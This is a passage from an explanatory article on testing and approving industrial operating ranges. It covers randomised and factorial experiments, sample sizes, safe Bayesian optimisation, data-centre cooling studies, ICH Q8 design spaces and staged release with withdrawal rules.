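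Another approach is to bound the fault rate without assuming anything about confounders. Of the 2,000 batches, 1,000 ran hot, and 130 of those were faulty. If the other 1,000 had also run hot, anywhere from none to all of them might have been faulty. The fault rate under do(high) is therefore between 130/2,000 = 6.5% and 1,130/2,000 = 56.5%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Knowledge of the process can narrow the range of possible fault rates. Suppose the engineers are confident that extra heat never prevents a fault. The 185 cool batches that were faulty would then have been faulty at the high temperature too, so the fault rate under do(high) is at least (130 + 185)/2,000 = 15.75%. This is above the 15% limit, so the plant can reject the high temperature without having recorded feed quality. The conclusion depends on the engineers being right about heat, but their belief is easier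 to examine than a claim that nothing relevant is missing from the database.

Analysts can also test their method on an outcome that the setting could not have affected. Jung and colleagues did this with data from randomised trials, using outcomes measured before treatment began. A plant could check whether furnace temperature appears to affect defects that inspectors found before the batch entered the furnace. An apparent effect would be a sign of leftover confounding. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that confounding is absent, since a hidden factor may cause defects in the furnace without causing earlier ones.

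### Settings that hardly moved

All of these methods work only if the setting varied in the records. Schwarz and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually hold recipe settings constant once a product is in full production, and that the effect of these settings "can hardly be estimated from production data alone". The LED records were informative because operators made different decisions about similar panels. The same records contain much less information about the phosphor mixture or the spray settings, which are the kind of quantities that need an operating range.

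## How should a proposed operating range be tested on the plant?

To test a proposed range, a plant chooses settings for a series of batches in advance, including the extreme combinations the range would allow, and assigns them to the batches at random. If the results are good, it releases the range in stages, with a rule agreed beforehand for when to withdraw it. The number of batches needed depends mainly on how common faults are and how small a difference the test must detect. For very rare failures, the plant cannot afford to run enough batches.

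### What random assignment does

Suppose the furnace plant tosses a coin for each of its next 300 batches and runs the batch hot on heads and cool on tails. The toss doesn't depend on the feed, so on average each temperature gets 75 clean batches and 75 dirty ones. The expected fault rates are 25% for the hot batches and 12.5% for the cool ones. These are the true rates when the plant imposes each temperature, and it can estimate them without recording feed quality. Tossing a coin also balances every other confounder on average, including those nobody has thought of.

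The coin balances the feed only on average. In a single experiment of this size, the two groups' shares of clean feed will typically differ by about 5 percentage points, which the usual significance tests allow for. Overrides are a more serious problem. If operators refuse to run dirty feed hot when it is assigned to run hot, comparing batches by the temperature actually used brings the confounding back. Comparing them by the temperature assigned avoids this, as in the haemoglobin trials, but understates the effect of heat.

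If the operators can see the feed grade, the plant can sort the batches into clean and dirty and randomise the temperature separately within each group, so that both temperatures get the same mix. This is called blocking, and it gives a more precise comparison than a plain coin toss. Plants often block on shift, material lot or machine. In the furnace example, blocking on feed cuts the standard error of the difference from 4.4 to 4.2 points, so the test needs about a tenth fewer batches for the same precision. The reduction is larger for a continuous measurement that depends strongly on the blocking factor.

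Run order matters because conditions in a plant drift over time. Suppose wear in the furnace insulation steadily adds 10 points to the fault rate over the 300 batches. If the plant ran all the cool batches first, the wear would make the hot ones look 5 points worse relative to the cool ones. A random order spreads the effect of the wear over both temperatures.

Testing combinations of settings in random order is slow when a setting takes a long time to change. Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, ran 77 combinations of six settings on an injection moulding machine, with 20 cycles of each. To save time, they grouped combinations with the same mould and melt temperatures. Such grouping is a common compromise, but any drift between groups then looks like an effect of temperature.

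Replication means changing the settings, then resetting them and running the same combination again. Twenty cycles in a row share any error in reaching the temperature, so 1,540 cycles provide far fewer than 1,540 independent tests of that temperature. The Hitachi ABB test had a similar weakness because all 24 wafers came from one batch.

### Why the corners need testing

An operating range usually covers several settings, and operators may combine any values inside it. Consider an invented moulding process with a fault limit of 10% and these true fault rates:

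| | Holding pressure 300 bar | Holding pressure 500 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel at 225 °C | 4% | 7% |
| Barrel at 240 °C | 6% | 22% |

An engineer who tests one setting at a time starts at 225 °C and 300 bar, where the fault rate is 4%. Raising only the temperature to 240 °C gives a rate of 6%, and raising only the pressure to 500 bar gives 7%. All three results meet the limit, so the engineer approves 225 to 240 °C and 300 to 500 bar. These ranges allow operators to run at 240 °C and 500 bar together, which the engineer never tested. If the two effects added up, the fault rate there would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9%, but it is 22%.

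Heat adds 2 points at low pressure and 15 at high pressure. The difference of 13 points is the interaction. A factorial design measures this interaction by testing every combination of settings, here all four cells of the table.

The factorial design also needs fewer batches. With 75 batches in each cell, the plant can compare 150 batches at one temperature with 150 at the other, and reuse the same 300 to compare the pressures. Testing one setting at a time, with 150 batches at each of three combinations, takes 450 batches and never tests the bad corner. The interaction is harder to measure than an average effect because its standard error is twice as large.

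Each extra setting doubles the number of corners, so a range over six settings has 64. Engineers can run a carefully chosen fraction of them if they assume that interactions among three or more settings are small. They should also run some batches in the middle of the range, since faults could be more common there even if the results at the corners are good.

### Response surfaces and evolutionary operation

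In 1951, George Box and K. B. Wilson described what became response surface methods in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions*. Rotari and Kulahci credit the paper with much of industry's acceptance of experiments. Experiments in an industrial plant give results quickly, unlike those that depend on a harvest, so an engineer can use each small experiment to design the next.

The work usually begins with a small factorial experiment around the current settings. If raising the temperature by one step cuts a defect score by 4 and raising the pressure by one step cuts it by 2, the next runs move two steps in temperature for every step in pressure. When the improvement stops, the engineer runs a larger design and fits a curved surface:

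y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂² + b₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the settings, scaled so that −1 and +1 are the ends of the tested range. The squared terms describe curvature, and the last term describes the interaction. Testing each setting at only two levels can't reveal curvature, so a central composite design adds points at the centre and along each axis. Muaz and colleagues' 77 combinations formed such a design, with 64 corner points, 12 axial points and one centre point.

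Suppose the fitted fault rate, in per cent, is 4 + 2x₁² + 2x₂² + 2x₁x₂, and the limit is 8%. With x₂ at 0, every tested value of x₁ is acceptable. With x₂ at +1, x₁ can't go above 0.62. The safe region is therefore not a rectangle, and a separate range for each setting either includes bad combinations or excludes some good ones. The fitted formula is also a learned response curve, but because the settings were chosen at random, it describes the effect of imposing them, at least within the tested region and to the extent that it fits the data.

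In 1957, Box proposed evolutionary operation for plants that can't stop production for an experiment. The plant keeps making saleable product while it cycles through a small pattern of settings, such as the four corners of a square around its usual operating point. After enough cycles, the engineers move the centre of the pattern towards the best corner and start again.

Small changes are safe, but their effects take many batches to measure. If yield varies between batches with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a half-point effect with 80% power takes about 126 cycles of four batches, or roughly 500 batches. Detecting a one-point effect takes about 126 batches. Distinguishing a 10% fault rate from a 9% rate takes far more, about 13,500 batches at each setting. Evolutionary operation is therefore best suited to continuous measurements such as yield. It also gives little information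 about where a process starts to fail, because the changes are kept small enough to avoid that point.

### How many batches?

To compare two fault rates p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the approximate number of batches at each setting is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the furnace, this is 7.84 × 0.297 / 0.0156, or about 150. The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks:

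| What the plant wants to show | Batches needed |
|---|---|
| 12.5% differs from 25% | 150 at each setting |
| 10% differs from 12% | About 3,840 at each setting |
| A setting with a true rate of 12.5% meets a 15% limit | About 1,200 at that setting |
| A rate is below 1%, if no faults occur | 300 |
| A rate is below 0.01%, if no faults occur | 30,000 |

Three hundred batches are usually enough to show that the low temperature is better than the high one. Showing that the low temperature meets the limit (third row) takes about 1,200 batches, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, because 12.5% is so close to 15%. An experiment planned only to find the better setting will often be too small to approve a range.

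The last two rows assume that no faults were observed. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of seeing no faults in 300 batches is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 clean batches show only that the rate is probably below 1%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean batches.

### Failures too rare or dangerous to count

Suppose a plant can tolerate at most one runaway reaction in 100,000 batches. It would need about 300,000 batches without a runaway to support the claim that the proposed range meets that limit, and it can't keep running a dangerous process until something goes wrong. Most of the evidence that the range is safe therefore has to come from something other than counting batches.

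Engineers can use a physical model to calculate the temperature at which the cooling system can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it. They can also simulate failures that they would not deliberately cause in the plant, such as a failed pump or a jammed valve. They can then run experiments at safe settings to check whether the model predicts ordinary batches correctly, though good agreement there doesn't prove that the model holds near the danger point.

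An early-warning measurement, such as peak temperature, provides more information per batch than a count of failures does. Suppose a runaway starts at 180 °C and the peak temperature in 100 test batches averages 150 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The margin is then six standard deviations, and if peak temperatures were normally distributed, about one batch in a billion would reach 180 °C. But 100 batches can't show that the distribution stays normal that far from the average, and if no valve jammed during the tests, they provide no information about the effect of a jammed valve. A small margin is therefore a stronger reason to reject a range than a large margin is to approve one.

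Several kinds of evidence together can still make a strong case without a randomised trial. Rotari and Kulahci recall that the statistician R. A. Fisher, who pioneered randomised experiments, rejected the observational evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered the objections in detail and concluded that, given the evidence as a whole, they could not consider smoking harmless.

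### Using the records to decide what to test

Historical records are useful for choosing which settings to test in an experiment. Rotari and Kulahci used them to look for what affects the tensile strength of parts made by an industrial 3D-printing process. They had 53 process variables but only 18 production batches. They ranked the variables with a random forest, but many were correlated, so the ranking was unreliable and gave no natural cut-off. They therefore used a variant of random forest designed for correlated inputs, which kept three variables.

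The process engineers found all three plausible. One describes how the machine forms each thin layer, another is the temperature at which the layers fuse, and the last is an exposure to light that gradually deteriorates. The engineers could not set these measurements directly, so they traced them to three machine parameters that they could set.

The team then ran all eight combinations of high and low values, once each. Two of the three factors appeared to affect strength:

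| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 37.801 | 0.105 | below 0.0001 |
| Factor 2 | 0.503 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Factor 3 | 0.315 | 0.105 | 0.031 |

With the usual coding of −1 and +1, moving a factor from low to high changes strength by twice its coefficient. Strength rises by about 2.7% for Factor 2 and 1.7% for Factor 3.

The p-values are probably too small. Eight runs give eight numbers, and estimating the average, three main effects and four interactions uses all of them, so nothing is left to measure random variation. Rotari and Kulahci picked the two largest effects and fitted a model with only those, which treats the other five as noise. Choosing the largest effects first tends to make the remaining noise look smaller than it is. They skipped replication because of its cost and called the two effects "tentatively" significant. Running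 the eight combinations again would have given a direct measure of the noise. Without that measure, the experiment can't show that Factor 1 has no effect, only that any effect was too small to stand out.

Even so, the study reduced the experiment to an affordable size. A full factorial design with all 53 factors would need about nine quadrillion runs. Including an irrelevant setting wastes a few runs, but a real cause that the screen misses never gets tested. A screen based on records will tend to miss settings the plant held constant and those whose effects a controller hid. Engineers should therefore add any setting they suspect on physical grounds, whatever its rank. For the printing process, Rotari and Kulahci recommend adding runs at the centre to check for curvature, then axial runs if there is any. So far, the experiment has identified settings to adjust, but not a range.

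### Data-centre cooling, with and without exploration

Two projects at Google show how much a little deliberate variation can add to historical data. In the earlier one, described in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao (2014) trained a neural network on 184,435 historical samples covering about two years, with 19 inputs such as server load, weather, setpoints and the number of chillers running. The network predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Gao drew response curves by varying one model input while holding the others constant. The curves suggested that raising two water temperature setpoints by 3 °F would lower PUE by about 0.005.

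Google tried it for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half at the lower temperature, matching periods with similar server load and outdoor conditions. When only the cooling towers were running, average PUE was about 0.005 lower, as predicted. When the chillers were running too, there was no such difference. Gao explains that the chillers start only once the towers are at full capacity.

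The first result is a success for a curve learned from records, and at a PUE of 1.10 it would save 5% of the energy that doesn't reach the computers. However, nobody assigned the setpoints at random, so anything else that changed in those three weeks could have contributed. Switching between the two temperatures from day to day, in random order, would have been a stronger test for little extra work. The second result is an interaction, so an engineer who read only the average curve would have expected summer savings that did not occur.

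The later project, described in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018), controlled fans and water valves on the server floor. The team had plenty of records from the existing controllers but judged them insufficient, because those controllers kept the air leaving each cooling unit at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water. A model trained on the records might learn that offset instead of the effect of the fans and valves, the same problem as in Shalizi's thermostat example.

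They therefore let each control wander at random. Every 30 seconds, the program added a random amount to the current fan speed or valve opening:

new value = current value + v, where v is equally likely to lie anywhere between −Δ and +Δ

If the result was outside a safe range based on past operation, the program moved it back to the nearest limit. The maximum step Δ prevented sudden changes that might damage the equipment. After three hours, the team fitted a linear model of how temperatures and air pressures respond, then used it to choose the controls. They compared it with models learned from other data, running each for about a day:

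| Data used to learn the model | Amount | Average cost of fan power and water, near target conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 3 hours | 110.2 |
| Records of the existing controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| A controller acting on its latest best guess | 3 hours | 140.4 |

Three hours of exploration gave a better model than 56 times as much historical data. At every combination of water temperature and server load that the team compared, the controller based on exploration cost 3% to 11% less than the one trained on historical records. Over all the data, including times when conditions were off target, the two controllers' average costs were almost the same (115.9 and 116.6), but the one trained on records strayed from its targets more often. Each model was tested for only a day, so some of the difference could also come from conditions that the comparison did not capture.

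The last row shows that varying the controls isn't enough. That controller covered a wider range than the historical records, but it always took the action that looked best at the time and never explored.

Lazic and colleagues estimate a potential saving of about 9% in the cost of cooling the server floor, compared with the data centre's existing controllers. But the existing controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was low.

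During exploration, every fan and valve stayed within limits drawn from past operation. Exploration provided new information without extreme values because it varied the controls independently of the conditions. As the moulding example shows, limits on each control don't guarantee that every combination is safe, so a more hazardous process also needs limits on combinations.

### Exploring one step at a time

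Safe Bayesian optimisation is a way to explore unfamiliar settings without knowingly crossing a limit. It uses a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every setting x, with the uncertainty growing away from the tested points. If a high value is dangerous, the program may try only those settings where

μ(x) + β × σ(x) ≤ limit

Suppose impurity must stay below 5% and β is 2. At 236 °C the predicted impurity is 3.2% with an uncertainty of 0.6 points, which gives an upper bound of 4.4%, so the plant may run there. At 240 °C the prediction is 3.5% with an uncertainty of 1.2 points, which gives an upper bound of 5.9%, so the plant may not run there yet. After a run at 236 °C, the prediction at 240 °C might become 3.6% with an uncertainty of 0.6 points. The upper bound would then be 4.8%, and the program could try 240 °C next. At each step, the program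 has to balance looking for a better setting against enlarging the region classified as safe.

The method needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that the method can find only the best setting reachable from that starting point. It cannot reach a better region that lies beyond a dangerous one. It also needs a measurement that is informative after a single run, such as an impurity level. A fault rate is unsuitable because one good batch reveals very little about it. The method protects the plant only against hazards that somebody has included as limits.

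A valid uncertainty bound is the hardest requirement to meet. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, to their knowledge, all previous implementations of the most popular family of algorithms replaced the theoretically justified β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2. This removes the safety guarantee, and it led to violations in their numerical experiments. Calculating the justified β requires an upper bound on a mathematical measure of the unknown function's complexity, and the team knows of no way to derive that bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also describes safety violations caused by badly chosen Gaussian process parameters.

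Fiedler and colleagues' alternative relies on two quantities that engineers can discuss more easily, the steepest possible slope L and the largest possible measurement error E. If a run at x₀ gave a measurement y, another setting x is safe when

y + E + L × |x − x₀| ≤ limit

If impurity is 3.5% at 232 °C, the error is at most 0.3 points and the slope is at most 0.2 points per degree, the plant can raise the temperature by (5 − 3.5 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 6 °C, to 238 °C. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested the method on artificial functions, where it stayed safe and performed better than the earlier algorithms. Its guarantee depends entirely on the slope bound L and the error bound E. A resin that suddenly scorches has a much steeper slope than its behaviour at lower temperatures suggests.

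Results from process engineering are promising but modest. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes linked water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level fell to 44.8% without the safety layer, but there were no violations with it in five rounds of exploration lasting about 2,000 seconds. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) reports a case study of a photobioreactor, a vessel that uses light to grow microorganisms, in which a method that combined probabilistic limits with a trust region improved the process faster and with fewer violations than the alternatives. Reducing violations without eliminating them may be acceptable if a violation would spoil a batch, but not if it would cause an explosion.

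### How drug makers define a range

Drug manufacturing has formal rules for approving operating ranges, set out in ICH Q8, an international guideline also published by the FDA, the US drug regulator. A proven acceptable range is an interval of one process parameter within which the product meets its quality criteria while the other parameters stay constant. A design space is a region of combined material properties and process parameters that the manufacturer has shown to give acceptable quality. A set of proven acceptable ranges does not make a design space, for the same reason that the moulding engineer's two ranges did not.

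ICH Q8 gives an example with two parameters that affect how well a tablet dissolves. The second may be anywhere from 0 to 1.5 when the first is at 46, and the first may be anywhere from 43 to 54 when the second is at 0.8. A manufacturer can register the full curved region or a simpler rectangle inside it, from 44 to 53 for the first parameter and 0 to 1.1 for the second. The rectangle is somewhat less flexible but much easier for operators to follow.

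The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* (2017) allows a manufacturer to deliberately change one parameter within its proven acceptable range while the others stay at their targets or within their normal variation. If the acceptable range for one parameter depends on another, the manufacturer should put both into a design space, or give a range to only one and hold the other at its target.

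Existing production data can support a design space but may not be enough. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) says that a process run within narrow limits on fixed equipment may need additional studies, and calls for experiments to investigate interactions and set the ranges. EMA's *Quality by design* adds that manufacturers should repeat the key experiments to verify them, a step missing from the 3D-printing study.

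Most of these experiments take place in a laboratory or pilot plant, and a full-size vessel may heat or mix differently. EMA and FDA's *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* (2013) therefore asks manufacturers to check that the region still works at commercial scale. They don't have to repeat every experiment, test the whole region or find the point where the process fails. They usually start near the normal operating point. When they later move into an unverified part of the region, they may measure more quality attributes or measure them more often. If the product fails there, the design space may be wrong, and the manufacturer has to report any change to its boundaries.

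These rules don't require random assignment, so a manufacturer could satisfy them with an experiment that drift had distorted. Their main strength is that they treat an approved range as a claim about combinations and require the manufacturer to keep checking that claim.

### The cost objection

Many engineers object that experiments are too expensive for complex processes. In *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) write that the latest computer chips go through more than a thousand process steps. They add that classical designed experiments are often impractical because there are so many adjustable parameters, particularly while a plant is still developing a process or raising its yield.

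They propose using records to find the responsible steps. Their model predicts the lowest defect density that a wafer could reach if every later step went as well as possible. A step's score is the change in that prediction when the wafer goes through it, so a step that raises the predicted density scores highly. The score accounts for the order of the steps, which ordinary SHAP values ignore. But the model still learns from the routes that wafers happened to take, so a repair step could look harmful, as rework did in the raw LED records.

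A plant doesn't have to experiment on everything at once, which is where the objection is strongest. At Hitachi ABB, the team tested only two of the 200 processes. A plant could use Idé and Miyaguchi's scores in the same way, to choose a few steps to test directly.

A plant should also compare the losses from a test with the losses from a wrong range. The 300-batch furnace trial would produce about 56 faults, 9 more than the operators' usual practice. Imposing the high temperature on the next 2,000 batches without a trial would produce 185 more than usual practice. If a change is easy to reverse and its effects appear quickly, a plant might reasonably skip a separate experiment and treat the early stages of release as the test.

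### Release, monitoring and withdrawal

A cautious release begins with a few closely watched batches, which the plant holds back until inspectors have checked them. The plant then runs a randomly chosen tenth of its production in the new range, then half, and finally all of it. At the tenth and half stages, random selection makes the rest of production a fair comparison group, with the same weather, materials and wear. Hitachi ABB had no such group for its second chip.

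The plant should write down the rule for withdrawing the range before the release starts, while nobody is invested in its success. For the furnace, it could inspect the results in blocks of 50 batches and return to the old settings if 12 or more in any block are faulty. If the true fault rate is 12.5%, a given block has a 2% chance of triggering the rule. If it is 25%, the chance is 62% in the first block, 85% within two blocks and 94% within three. Over 1,000 batches, a good range has about a 30% chance of triggering the rule at least once, so a withdrawal should lead to an investigation, not automatic permanent rejection. Where a failure would be dangerous, the plant should base the rule on an early-warning measurement, such as peak temperature, and withdraw the range after a single bad reading.

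The plant should also monitor the conditions that the test results depended on, because counting faults can be a slow way to notice that those conditions have changed. In the furnace trial, the fault rate at the low temperature was 12.5% because half the feed was dirty. If a fraction d of the feed is dirty, the rate is 5% + 15% × d, which exceeds the 15% limit once d is more than two-thirds. If a new supplier's feed raises d above that level, even a properly tested range will fail, but a plant that records feed quality can withdraw the range before the faults appear.
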